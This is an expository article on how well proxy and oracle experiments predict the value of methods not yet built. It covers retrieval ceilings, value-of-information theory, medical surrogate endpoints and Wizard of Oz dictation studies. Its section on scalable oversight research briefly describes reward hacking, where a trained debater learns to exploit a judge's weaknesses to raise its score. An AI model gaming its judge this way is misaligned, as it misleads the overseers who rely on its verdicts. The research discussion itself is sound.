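# How well proxy and oracle experiments predict methods that have not been built

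## What proxy and oracle experiments are

A proxy experiment tests a future method by using a stand-in for a part, person or condition that is not yet available. The stand-in is often an oracle, a source of correct answers or perfect choices that a working system would not have. Building a new component can take months, so researchers run these tests to estimate beforehand how much it would help. Most examples come from machine learning. Many of them are from research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, where the systems themselves are among the parts not yet available.

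Consider a question-answering system with two stages. A search stage picks a document from a large collection, and a language model reads that document and writes an answer. The system answers 40% of a set of test questions correctly. Nobody has built a better search stage, and a researcher wants to know whether to try. The researcher bypasses the search stage and gives the model the correct document for every question, and the score rises to 70%. This shows that this model gains 30 points on these questions when it always has the correct document. The gain from a real search stage would depend on how often it finds the correct document and how well the model answers when it doesn't, neither of which the researcher has measured.

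In *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024) ran nearly this experiment. Their benchmark, FRAMES, has 824 questions, each of which takes between two and fifteen Wikipedia articles to answer. Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 40.8% correctly without search. With all the relevant articles in its prompt, it answered 72.9% correctly, which Krishna and colleagues called the upper bound for a perfect retrieval system. They also built some search stages, so readers can compare the oracle score with the scores of working systems.

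### Three substitutions

With *oracle access*, the researcher supplies correct answers or perfect choices at one point in a system and leaves the rest unchanged. The 70% in the opening case comes from oracle access. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) describes two levels of oracle access for questions about company filings. The first restricts the search to the correct filing, and the second restricts it to the correct pages within that filing. The rise in score from ordinary search to the first level measures how much the system loses by opening the wrong document, and any further rise at the second level measures how much it loses by looking in the wrong part of the right one. An oracle can also choose among finished answers. *FinExam-10K* (2026) tests several ways of answering financial questions, and its oracle score counts a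 question as correct if any of them got it right. No deployed system could choose this way, because it would need the answer key.

A *ground-truth substitute* replaces the standard used to judge a system, rather than a part of the system. It is a label, a planted fault or a reference model that researchers treat as the truth because the real truth is unavailable or hard to obtain. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) studied how well people without special knowledge could get reliable answers from an unreliable AI assistant. They started from a design in which experts grade the results, but used the answer keys of two existing multiple-choice tests instead, accepting that they could measure success less precisely without experts. Answer keys also have faults, and pilot runs found recurring formatting errors in one of the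 tests.

A *hand-simulated component* is a part of a planned system whose work people do during the experiment. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studied a program that captions photographs by detecting likely words, composing candidate sentences, and ranking the candidates. Paid online workers corrected the output of one step, and the researchers fed the corrections back into the running program to see whether the final captions improved. The researchers did not show the photograph to workers who stood in for the sentence-composing step, because that step does not receive it either. Without such precautions, people will use information that the real component would lack.

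These categories overlap. A worker who corrects a word list is a fallible oracle, and an answer key can be used both to pick the answers and to score them. It still helps to separate the categories because they go wrong in different ways. Oracle access tends to overstate how well the missing component will work. A faulty substitute for ground truth can raise or lower the measured score. A hand simulation can also err in either direction, depending on whether people do the job better or worse than the machine that eventually replaces them.

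### Baseline, ceiling and the share of the gap recovered

The *baseline* is the performance of the system without the new method, and the *ceiling* is its performance with the oracle in place. Once somebody has a *full implementation*, which works end to end with no oracle and no stand-in, its score usually falls somewhere between the two, and a simple ratio expresses where:

share of the gap recovered = (achieved score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

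Suppose a team later builds the better search stage and the complete system scores 52%. Its share of the oracle test's improvement is (52 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 12/30 = 0.4. A share of 0 means no improvement over the baseline, and a share of 1 means that the real component did as well as the perfect one. The share can also be negative or greater than 1.

The FRAMES scores, all from Gemini 1.5 Pro, give the following shares.

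| What the model had to work with | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No search (baseline) | 0.408 | 0 |
| Two articles from one keyword search | 0.452 | 0.14 |
| Four articles from one keyword search | 0.474 | 0.21 |
| Five rounds of search, two articles per query, no advice on planning | about 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Five rounds of search, ten articles per query, advice on planning | 0.66 | 0.79 |
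| All the correct articles (ceiling) | 0.729 | 1 |

Some papers call the ratio *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. The name comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), who trained strong language models on labels produced by weak ones in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their baseline is the weak model's score, and their ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the same formula in full. Burns and colleagues point out that correct labels will not exist for tasks that people cannot evaluate. The ceiling, and therefore the ratio, would be impossible to compute for those tasks, which are the ones that motivated the research.

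The ratio also doesn't show the size of the gap. Recovering half of a 30-point gap matters more than recovering half of a two-point gap, but both give a ratio of 0.5. When the baseline and the ceiling are only two points apart, a half-point error in the achieved score changes the ratio by 0.25.

### Four conclusions that researchers draw

A researcher might use a jump like the one from 40% to 70% to set a ceiling on the gain (no search stage can add more than 30 points), make a point estimate of how much a good search stage will add, rank search ahead of some other part of the system as the thing to work on, or decide to build the search stage. All four uses need support from outside the experiment.

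The ceiling looks like the safest of them, but it holds only if, roughly, the rest of the system stays the same and the "correct" input really is the best input. Both conditions failed on FRAMES. On questions that call for numerical reasoning, the multi-round search beat the oracle, perhaps because it found useful articles that the question writers had not listed. Other systems later passed the oracle's overall score of 72.9%. *Open Deep Search* (2025), which pairs a search agent with the language model DeepSeek-R1, reports 75.3% with an average of 3.39 web searches per question, and the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from a team at Alibaba, reports 90.6%. These results don't contradict the 72.9%, which was the ceiling for one model reading one set of articles in a single pass. But anyone who took it as the limit of what search could do on these questions would have been wrong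 by almost 18 points within about a year.

A point estimate requires knowing how good the real component will be and how well the rest of the system works when that component is imperfect. Suppose that in the opening case the model answers 70% of questions correctly when it has the right document and 25% when it has a wrong one. If the search stage finds the right document for a proportion *p* of the questions, and misses are no more common on hard questions than on easy ones, the system scores 0.70*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*). A score of 40% then implies that the present search stage succeeds a third of the time, and a new one that succeeds 60% of the time would raise the score to 52%. But if the model answers only 10% correctly with wrong documents, the same 40% implies that the present search stage succeeds half the time, and the new one would raise the score to only 46%. The oracle result is 70%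 in both cases, so it gives no basis for choosing between the two estimates.

Krishna and colleagues built two multi-round systems with the same model and keyword-matching formula, yet one recovered about a third of the gap and the other nearly four fifths. The better system retrieved more articles per query, and its instructions included examples of good search sequences and told the model not to repeat itself. No one could have predicted from the oracle score how much these details would matter. As a partial remedy, Nushi and colleagues suggest deliberately degrading the oracle by passing on only some of the human corrections. This gives a curve instead of a single point, but researchers still have to guess where on the curve the real component will fall.

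Rankings of components can be more reliable than the estimates behind them, because an error that inflates every estimate equally leaves the order intact. In the captioning study, workers judged 57.8% of the original captions satisfactory. Human corrections to the word detector raised this to 68.0%, corrections to the sentence composer to 59.3%, and corrections to the final ranking step to 73.6%. This result was useful because the designers had expected the detector to matter most. However, it ranks the steps by the gain from perfect repairs, or repairs as near to perfect as the workers could manage. If engineers can get most of the way to human performance in detecting objects but only a little of the way in ranking captions, the detector is the better investment. The steps also interact. Some corrections to the word list made the captions worse, because the sentence composer rated the corrected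 words as an unlikely combination and produced a sentence about something else. A better composer could therefore change the order.

Deciding whether to build a method also depends on the work of building and running it, which an oracle test doesn't measure. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) considers a router, a component that sends each task to whichever model handles it best. An oracle that picks the best configuration for each of four benchmarks reaches a weighted score of 0.796, against 0.776 for the best single configuration used throughout. A deployed router would gain at most 0.020 this way, and it would add delay and engineering work and need some estimate of its own uncertainty. Oracle tests are most useful to someone deciding what to build when they show a low ceiling like this one, which can justify dropping an idea. A high ceiling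 would justify only further investigation. However, this oracle chose once per benchmark, and a router that chose separately for every question, as the oracle in *FinExam-10K* does, might gain more.

### Oracle tests as diagnosis

Researchers can also use an oracle without forecasting anything. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the trading records of 2,000 accounts to test whether language models can predict what particular people will do on a prediction market, where users bet on public events. A model that sees nothing of a user's past correctly predicts which side of a bet the user will end up on 53% of the time, and the best result with a summary of the user's earlier behaviour is 73%. Yang and colleagues also ran oracle experiments, in which they gave the models stronger structured signals than the ordinary inputs contain. They write that these experiments are "not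 proposed as deployable methods" and are meant to estimate how much room for improvement remains and to diagnose errors.

The diagnosis separates two kinds of failure. In an *interface failure*, the user's history contains the relevant evidence, but the input does not present it in a form the model can use. Better summaries and retrieval can address this. In an *observability failure*, even strong signals cannot settle the answer because the user's decision depended on something outside the record, such as a financial constraint or a strategy pursued elsewhere. This calls for different data. A large improvement under the oracle is fairly good evidence of an interface failure. A small improvement is harder to interpret, since the model may have been unable to exploit a signal that a stronger model might be able to use.

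### Why oversight research depends on stand-ins

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Researchers mainly have in mind systems that would outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. These systems do not exist yet, so every experiment has to use a substitute, which Bowman and colleagues gave as the reason why empirical work on the problem is not straightforward. A second problem will remain even after such systems are built, because if a supervisor cannot check the work, an experimenter who knows no more than the supervisor cannot check whether the supervision succeeded. Researchers therefore choose tasks with known answers, hide the answers from the supervisor, and use this supervisor as a model of a future one who cannot check an AI system's work.

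In this research, a *judge* is the person or model that decides whether an answer is right after hearing arguments about it. In *debate*, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. In *consultancy*, a comparison condition, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which may be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this to the ordinary situation of a person deciding whether to accept what one model says. In *open consultancy*, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. In *sandwiching* experiments, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, non-experts supervise a model on a task that experts can grade afterwards. *Reward hacking* occurs when a trained model raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring rather than by doing the task better.

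A single experiment can use several stand-ins at once. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models in place of human judges, present-day models in place of superhuman ones, and known answers in place of expert assessment. Debate gave more accurate judgments than consultancy on all nine of their tasks, but they warned that consultancy was probably a weak comparison, because the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead let every participant argue for its own view. Debate then did better with three of five pairs of models and made no difference with the other two. Five pairs is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a ranking of oversight methods can depend on the comparison condition and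 on the models available.

Kenton and colleagues also prompted existing models to debate instead of training them to win, and used the judge's accuracy as a proxy for how useful its verdicts would be in training. As they say, this is a sensible first check, and it takes far fewer resources. But it also removes the pressure that produces reward hacking, because a model that has never been rewarded for persuading a particular judge has had no occasion to learn that judge's weaknesses.

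## When a perfect component sets a ceiling on a real one

In the 1950s and 1960s, decision theorists showed why imperfect information can't be worth more than perfect information. Their result applies to oracle tests if we treat the missing component as a source of information and the rest of the system as the decision-maker. For instance, a search stage supplies evidence about which answer is correct, and the language model uses that evidence to pick an answer. However, real systems can violate each of the proof's assumptions.

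### The value of perfect information

Let θ be the unknown state of the world, p(θ) the probability that a decision-maker gives each state beforehand (the *prior*), and u(a, θ) the payoff from action a in state θ. With no further information, the decision-maker has to pick one action to cover every state, and the best expected payoff is

max over a of [ Σ p(θ) u(a, θ) ]

where the sum runs over the states. If somebody reveals the state first, the decision-maker can pick the best action for each state separately, and the expected payoff becomes

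Σ p(θ) [ max over a of u(a, θ) ]

The second quantity minus the first is the *expected value of perfect information*. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* credits the idea to the statisticians Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, and describes how conservation planners use it to choose which uncertainties to research. Raiffa and Schlaifer measured the value as a gain in expected utility. Ronald Howard, in work published from 1966 on, measured it as the most a person should pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows that this difference can matter when people dislike risk. A benchmark that awards one point per correct answer uses Raiffa and Schlaifer's measure.

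Now replace the revealed state with an imperfect signal y. After each signal the decision-maker updates the probabilities to p(θ | y) and chooses again, which gives

Σ p(y) [ max over a of Σ p(θ | y) u(a, θ) ]

Inside the brackets, the decision-maker must choose one action for all the states that remain possible. Allowing a different action for each state can't lower the payoff. If we make that change for every signal and average over the signals, the probabilities p(θ | y) return to the prior and the expression becomes the payoff under perfect information. So no signal can be worth more than perfect information. A free signal also can't have negative value for this decision-maker, who can always ignore it.

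Holmstrom (2003), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, illustrates the same argument for two states with a graph of the best available payoff against the probability of the first state. The curve bends upwards because it follows the highest of several straight lines, one for each action. A signal moves the decision-maker from the prior to one of several new probabilities on either side of it, and the signal's value is the height of the chord between them above the curve, measured at the prior. Perfect information moves the probability to 0 or 1, which gives the highest chord.

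### Blackwell's theorem

Imperfect components don't always fall into a single order, and the statistician David Blackwell worked out when they do. One signal is *more informative* than another if every decision-maker can do at least as well with it, whatever the prior, the actions and the payoffs. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took this definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman and tied it to a simpler test. Signal A is a *garbling* of signal B if someone who sees only B could produce a signal that behaves exactly like A by adding random noise that doesn't depend on the state. Blackwell's theorem is that B is more informative than A if and only if A is a garbling of B. He proved the harder direction for two states in 1951 and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent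 Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

Anyone who knows the true state can imitate any noisy signal about it, so perfect information is always at least as useful as a noisy signal. But for many pairs of noisy signals, which one is more useful depends on the costs of different errors. Suppose half of a factory's parts are faulty. Inspector A flags every faulty part and half of the sound ones, while inspector B flags half of the faulty parts and none of the sound ones. Both are right 75% of the time. If installing a faulty part costs 10 and scrapping a sound one costs 1, the best use of A's reports has an average cost of 0.25 per part, compared with 0.5 for B's. If the two costs are swapped, B's reports have the lower average cost, by the same margin.

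This limits what researchers can learn by degrading an oracle to the accuracy they expect of a real component. An oracle that errs at random 25% of the time has the same accuracy as either inspector, but it makes a different kind of error, and its value to the rest of the system is different too.

### An informative signal can be worth nothing

Suppose there are two possible states with prior probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and a correct guess scores 1 while a wrong one scores 0. Without more information, the best strategy is to guess the first state every time, which scores 0.6 on average. Perfect information raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.4.

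Suppose instead that the decision-maker sees a signal that points to the true state with probability *q*, where *q* is at least 0.5 and is the same in both states. A signal for the first state changes nothing, since that was already the guess. When the signal points to the second state, either the second state is true and the signal is right (probability 0.4*q*), or the first state is true and the signal is wrong (probability 0.6(1 − *q*)). Switching to the second state helps only if 0.4*q* is larger than 0.6(1 − *q*), which requires *q* to be above 0.6. Beyond that point, the decision-maker should always follow the signal and will be right with probability *q*. The signal therefore adds max(0, *q* − 0.6) to the probability of being right.

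| Accuracy of the signal | Gain with optimal use | Share of the ceiling | Change if the system always follows the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

In this example, an oracle test would raise the success rate from 60% to 100%. A real component with 80% accuracy would deliver half of that gain, and one with 60% accuracy would deliver none. The 60% signal carries information, and it would raise the success rate from 50% to 60% if the two states were equally likely. But with these priors it is never strong enough to change the guess. The last column describes a cruder system that follows the signal without weighing it against the prior. A new component can make such a system less accurate, which cannot happen to the decision-maker in the proof.

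People who apply these methods to health policy measure the two quantities separately. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the value of perfect information as the maximum benefit from further research, and uses the expected value of sample information for a particular dataset of a particular size. An oracle test estimates something like the value of perfect information, but someone deciding whether to build a method needs something like the expected value of sample information.

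### Gains from separate fixes do not add up

Researchers often run one oracle test per component and compare the gains. Suppose a system succeeds only when two independent parts both work, and each works half the time. The system then succeeds 25% of the time. Making either part perfect raises this to 50%, so each oracle test shows a gain of 25 points. Making both perfect raises it to 100%, a gain of 75 points, which is more than the 50 points the two separate gains add up to.

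If either part alone is enough for success, the error is in the opposite direction, because the second perfect part adds nothing. That system starts at 75%, and a perfect version of either part takes it to 100%. In some other problems, no single fix helps. Someone guessing whether two fair coins match gains nothing from seeing one coin but is always right after seeing both. A small oracle gain for one component may therefore mean only that some other component is still failing.

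Amdahl's law applies the same reasoning to speed. If one step takes 40% of a program's running time, then even an infinitely fast version of that step makes the program only 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast, because the other 60% of the running time remains.

### Conditions for a true ceiling

An oracle score is a ceiling on what a real component can achieve if the rest of the system stays fixed and makes good use of the better input, and if the metric is the one that matters.

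The rest of a system rarely stays fixed. Engineers who install a new search stage may also change the language model or let it search several times, and later systems beat the oracle score on the FRAMES questions this way. John Gustafson raised a similar objection to Amdahl's law in 1988, arguing that people with faster computers tend to run larger problems, which changes each step's share of the total time.

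Even in a fixed system, an oracle sets a ceiling only if its output contains everything useful that a real component's output might contain. In Blackwell's terms, the real output must be a garbling of the oracle's. The proof guarantees this by defining the state as everything that affects the payoff, but an oracle usually supplies something narrower, such as the correct label. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) constructed an example where the condition fails. Two models sort the same points into classes, their errors offset each other, and a third model uses the pattern of agreement and disagreement to classify every point correctly. Replacing one of the first two with a model that makes no errors makes the third worse, even after retraining, because the old errors carried evidence that the correct labels lack. Wu and colleagues concede that the example may look contrived,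 but they expect similar patterns wherever two models learn related targets, such as whether a user will click on an advertisement and whether they will then buy the product.

The second condition, good use of the input, can fail in two opposite ways. In one, the rest of the system has adapted to poor input and cannot make use of the oracle. Suppose the designer in the two-state example has only a signal of 60% accuracy and sensibly makes the system ignore it. If a researcher feeds perfect information into that system, the score stays at 0.6, and the oracle test shows no gain from a component that could add 0.4. Similarly, a language model that has learned to ignore unreliable search results could ignore the right document when it gets one. The remedy is to retrain or retune the rest of the system for each kind of input, using the same procedure each time. "Fixed" then means that the design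 stays the same, though its settings may change.

Retraining helps, but Wu and colleagues found that it isn't always enough. They studied a system like one a self-driving car might use. One model estimates distances from a pair of cameras, and two detectors use those estimates to locate cars and pedestrians in three dimensions. They trained the distance model against a different error measure, which cut its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, and then retrained the detectors. The scores below are average precision, a measure of detection quality from 0 to 100, for the first of the two detector designs they tried.

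| Distance estimates | Cars | Pedestrians within 20 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.91 | 34.42 |
| Improved model | 38.75 | 27.64 |
| Correct distances (oracle) | 68.06 | 55.19 |

The oracle showed room for a gain of 28 points on cars and 21 on pedestrians, but the better component lowered both scores, recovering −0.04 of the gap for cars and −0.33 for pedestrians. Nothing exceeded the ceiling, but it would have been wrong to infer from it that better distance estimates would improve detection.

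The pedestrian result is an example of the second kind of failure, in which the downstream part works with perfect input but not with input that is only improved. The new distance model was more accurate within 20 metres, the range in which Wu and colleagues scored the pedestrian detector. However, the detector had also trained on pedestrians further away, whose outlines had probably become noisier, and this seems to have harmed what it learned about their shape. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the detector scored 34.20 with the new distance model and 30.53 with the original one. Even so, 34.20 is slightly below the original system's 34.42. With their second detector design, the score rose from 43.02 in the original system to 46.14 after both changes.

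The results for cars point to the third condition, because the measure on which the new model had improved was not the one that mattered for detecting cars. Most of the cars were relatively far away, and the new model had gained accuracy on near points at the expense of far ones. Beyond 20 metres its error was 1.20, against about 1.1 for the old model. Similarly, a whole system's benchmark score can rise without the system becoming more useful. In medicine, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration approved encainide and flecainide because they suppress irregular heartbeats, but the drugs turned out to harm patients.

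### How to measure whether proxies predict

Cases like these show that a proxy can fail, but not how often. To estimate how often, researchers would need to compare the gain a proxy experiment estimated with the gain the full implementation later achieved, across many methods. Medical statisticians have worked on the equivalent problem for decades. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that stands in for the outcome doctors care about, usually because it is available sooner. For example, a trial might record the time until a tumour grows instead of the time until the patient dies.

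*Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. In practice, the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect, so that once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't improve the prediction of the true outcome. Few oracle tests could meet an equivalent standard, because systems with the same oracle ceiling can perform very differently, as the two multi-round search systems on FRAMES did.

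The standard is also hard to check, because failing to detect a leftover effect of treatment doesn't prove that there is none. One alternative was to calculate the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) report in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* that this figure was 134% in two ovarian cancer trials, which is impossible for a true proportion. They proposed measuring two kinds of association instead. Individual-level association is high when patients who do well on the surrogate also do well on the true endpoint. Trial-level association is high when trials in which the treatment had a larger effect on the surrogate also showed a larger effect on the true endpoint. The simplest trial-level measure is R², the squared correlation between the two sets of treatment effects.

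Buyse and colleagues analysed four trials in advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients, and split the two largest by treatment centre to get 50 units. The treatment effect on time to progression predicted the effect on survival very well, with a trial-level R² of 0.94. They also used the larger trials to predict the results of the two smaller ones. In the first, with 274 patients, the predicted effect on the logarithm of survival time was 0.17 and the observed effect was 0.14. In the second, with 125 patients, the predicted effect was 0.10 and the observed effect was 0.03. The standard errors were between 0.13 and 0.22, so neither trial was a severe test of the predictions.

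Buyse and colleagues' other example was a trial in macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The surrogate was the change in a patient's vision after six months, and the true endpoint was the same measurement after a year. The R² was only 0.69 across 36 centres and 0.48 at the individual level, and they judged both too low to rely on. So even when a proxy closely resembles its target, that isn't enough to establish that it predicts the target.

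For oracle tests, methods take the place of trials, and test questions take the place of patients. Suppose oracle tests predict gains of 10, 20 and 30 points for three methods, and the finished versions gain 4, 8 and 12. The proxy overstates every gain by the same factor, but R² is 1, and a researcher could correct the next estimate by multiplying it by 0.4. If the finished versions gain 8, 4 and 12 instead, the average gain is still 8 points, but R² falls to 0.25 and the ranking of the first two methods is reversed. An average share of the gap recovered does not distinguish these two cases.

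Question-by-question agreement between a component's success and the full system's success is a poor guide to how much a better component would help. A model may answer correctly more often when the search stage has found the right document partly because some questions are easy for both. A better search stage would then help less than the pattern suggests. Medical statisticians face the same problem when something else influences both a surrogate and the outcome it stands in for. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcomes worse.

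More test questions don't make up for a shortage of methods either. *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* found a trial-level R² of 0.69 across 11 prostate cancer trials with 9,927 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.87. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care counts a correlation as high only if the lower end of that interval is at least 0.72. The timing of the measurements also matters. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* (2026) found an R² of 0.51 across 15 breast cancer trials. In nine trials, it could compare the surrogate as first reported with survival after long follow-up, which is closer to how people would use a forecast. The R² for those trials was 0.31, and the confidence interval for the correlation included zero.

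Medicine often skips the exercise too. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined cancer appraisals by NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. The appraisals reported a measure of association for only six of 37 apparent surrogate endpoints.

### Which pairs reach the record

Published machine-learning papers give a skewed sample of pairs that match a proxy result with the result of the finished method. Teams seldom build a method after a poor proxy result, so most pairs include a promising one. Nobody finds out how many of the rejected methods would have worked. Some might have had poor proxy results only because the rest of the system had adapted to bad input or a second component needed fixing first. The missing pairs also narrow the range of proxy results, which tends to weaken the correlation in the remaining pairs.

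Publication removes a different set of ideas, because teams publish fewer of their failures. Suppose that 40 of 100 ideas do well in oracle tests, and teams build all 40. Ten work. The teams publish all ten successes but only five of the 30 failures. A reader would see ten successes in 15 attempts and conclude that a good oracle result leads to a working method two thirds of the time, when the true figure is a quarter. The reader would learn nothing about the other 60 ideas. Selection also inflates the proxy estimates, since the best result out of many is usually partly due to luck.

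The two filters can bias the measured correlation in different directions, so there is no standard correction for the published record. The ovarian cancer trials avoided the first filter because doctors followed patients for years whether or not the treatment had delayed progression, so every trial supplied both numbers. In a comparable study of oracle tests, researchers would have to record each estimate before anyone built the method, build even some of the methods with poor estimates, and publish every result.

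## People acting out a component that does not exist yet

Dictation software is one of the few technologies for which researchers have both a forecast and its outcome. In the early 1980s John Gould and colleagues at IBM studied a "listening typewriter", a machine that would type whatever its user said. No such machine existed, so a human typist transcribed users' speech. Other researchers later measured how well people worked with real speech recognition.

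### The Wizard of Oz method

Researchers call an experiment like Gould's a *Wizard of Oz* study, after the character in L. Frank Baum's novel who operates an apparition from behind a curtain. A hidden person, the wizard, does the machine's work, usually while the user believes the machine is real. Green and Wei-Haas (1985), in *The Wizard of Oz*, trace the idea to Alphonse Chapanis's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, where researchers conceived it in 1975 as the "experimenter in the loop technique". Jeff Kelley put the present name into print in his thesis from the same laboratory. He seems to have coined it at a seminar, when somebody asked what would happen if a subject saw the experimenter.

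The method can predict how well people would perform with the finished machine, which was Gould's question. It can also predict how people would behave towards the machine, which designers need to know before they can build it. Kelley wanted a computerised calendar that understood ordinary English. At first an experimenter translated each request into a form the database accepted, and Kelley used the collected requests to write a language-processing program. The experimenter then dealt only with requests that the program could not handle. As Kelley improved the program, the experimenter did less and less, until the calendar ran unaided. In such a series the proxy experiment gradually becomes the full implementation, and at every stage the designer can see how much of the work still needs a person.

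### The listening typewriter

In Gould's experiments, as Green and Wei-Haas describe them, participants composed business letters by dictating into a microphone, and a skilled typist in another room entered the words at a terminal connected to an IBM mainframe. Words in the machine's supposed vocabulary appeared one at a time on the participant's screen. Editing was basic, with "nuts" erasing the last word and "nuts 5" erasing the last five. Cohen and Oviatt (1994), in *The Role of Voice in Human-Machine Communication*, add that Gould tested both beginners and people experienced at dictation, and compared the listening typewriter with dictating to a person and with writing by hand.

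Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz (1983) found that participants were as satisfied with a simulated listening typewriter as with the other methods. They predicted that people would probably write letters with a real one at least as efficiently as with traditional methods.

A group at the University of Dundee soon tested this forecast with a better simulation. A typist at an ordinary keyboard cannot keep up with normal speech, so Gould's participants had to speak slowly. *Listening typewriter simulation studies* (Newell, Arnott and colleagues, 1990) describes a simulation in which a shorthand-machine operator, who could keep up, replaced the typist. The output was about 95% accurate. *Experiments with a Full-Speed Speech-Driven Word Processor* (Murray, Arnott and colleagues, 1990) summarises the whole series of experiments from 1986 to 1990.

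Faster transcription did not make people write faster. In the first experiment people composed at 7.9 words per minute, which was slower than Gould's participants, and only 38% of the words they spoke ended up in the final document. They rated the system worse than writing by hand. In the second experiment 22 university students, told to ignore any errors, composed at 10.9 words per minute with the full editor, about the same as Gould's inexperienced dictators. But the same students wrote by hand at 17.9 words per minute. The two laboratories therefore found roughly the same speed for beginners using the simulated machine, but disagreed about whether it could match handwriting. Gould's participants were office workers rather than students, which may explain some of the disagreement. A forecast that a new method will match an old one depends as much on measuring the old method as on simulating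 the new one.

In their first experiment, the Dundee group also told half of the participants about the operator and let the other half believe that the machine was real. Those who knew rated the system higher and were more impressed. According to Cohen and Oviatt, Gould had told his participants that they were speaking to a person, so his satisfaction ratings may have been too favourable for the same reason. Perhaps people are more tolerant of a typist than of a machine.

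The last Dundee experiment compared the speech-driven system with a dictating machine, a simple text editor and the participants' usual word processors. Speech was significantly slower than all three. People made an average of 43.9 edits per document by voice, compared with 14.6 in the text editor. Most of them dictated a draft and then corrected it, spending about 5 minutes dictating and 17 minutes editing. Even instantaneous dictation would have cut the total only from 22 minutes to 17. Murray and colleagues concluded that people would probably not accept a typewriter controlled only by speech unless they had to keep their hands free.

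A listening typewriter could have benefits other than speed. It displays the words as they arrive, whereas someone who dictates to a recorder has no text to look back at. Reece and Cumming, in *Evaluating Speech-Based Composition Methods*, used another hidden typist to study whether such a system makes writing less demanding. At Dundee, however, people tended to slow down when they could see their words.

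### What happened when real dictation arrived

By the late 1990s anyone could buy software that recognised continuous speech with a large vocabulary. Karat, Halverson and colleagues found in 1999 that people produced finished text faster by typing than with commercial dictation programs, because correcting errors took so long. According to figures that Human Factors International, a consultancy, took from their work, people dictated at 107 words per minute before correction but only about 25 after it. *User performance with speech recognition* (2001), a review concerned mainly with people who have physical disabilities, describes a similar gap between the systems' potential speed of 150 words per minute and the 8 to 30 that users achieved.

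Speaking at 107 words per minute takes 0.56 seconds per word, while the final rate of 25 words per minute works out to 2.4 seconds per word, so correcting errors took more than three quarters of the time. If the software got one word in twenty wrong, each mistake would have taken about 37 seconds to correct. Doubling the speaking speed with the same errors would raise the final rate only to 28 words per minute, while halving the number of errors would raise it to about 40. An experiment that replaces the software with a typist who rarely mishears leaves out most of this correction time.

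Larson and Mowatt (2003), in *Speech Error Correction*, report that 32% of corrections repaired problems that people had introduced during an earlier correction. At that rate, each original error leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.32), or about 1.5, corrections. People usually begin by repeating the word aloud, which risks another recognition error, and only later switch to a more reliable method such as typing.

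Because each error takes so much work to correct, a fairly small change in accuracy can decide whether speech is worth using. Cohen and Oviatt describe flight tests in which F-16 pilots gave spoken commands to their instruments. The pilots did best when the recogniser got more than 95% of words right, and below 90% the work of correcting errors outweighed the benefit. The two-state example in the previous section had a similar threshold, below which a signal had no value.

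Speech recognition eventually became good enough to test directly. In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages*, Ruan and colleagues (2016) asked people to enter given phrases on touchscreen phones by speech and by keyboard. They also measured the speed of the first transcription, before any correction, to estimate how fast speech entry would be with perfect recognition.

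| Dictation | Speed before correction | Speed after correction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial software, 1999 | 107 words per minute | about 25 words per minute | 4.3 |
| Phone, English, 2016 | 3.42 times keyboard speed | 2.93 times keyboard speed | 1.17 |
| Phone, Mandarin, 2016 | 4.32 times keyboard speed | 2.87 times keyboard speed | 1.50 |

Real speech input achieved 80% of the advantage over the keyboard that perfect recognition would have given in English, and 56% in Mandarin. Perfect recognition would have given a larger advantage in Mandarin, but errors reduced it more, so the actual advantage was nearly the same in both languages.

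Gould's forecast therefore failed for the desktop software of the 1990s, at least in comparison with typing, but came true for short phone messages about 33 years after he published it. Ruan and colleagues' test differed from his, because their participants copied phrases instead of composing letters, and speech was compared with a small touchscreen keyboard. Speech is also faster when people compose their own phone messages, but by a smaller margin.

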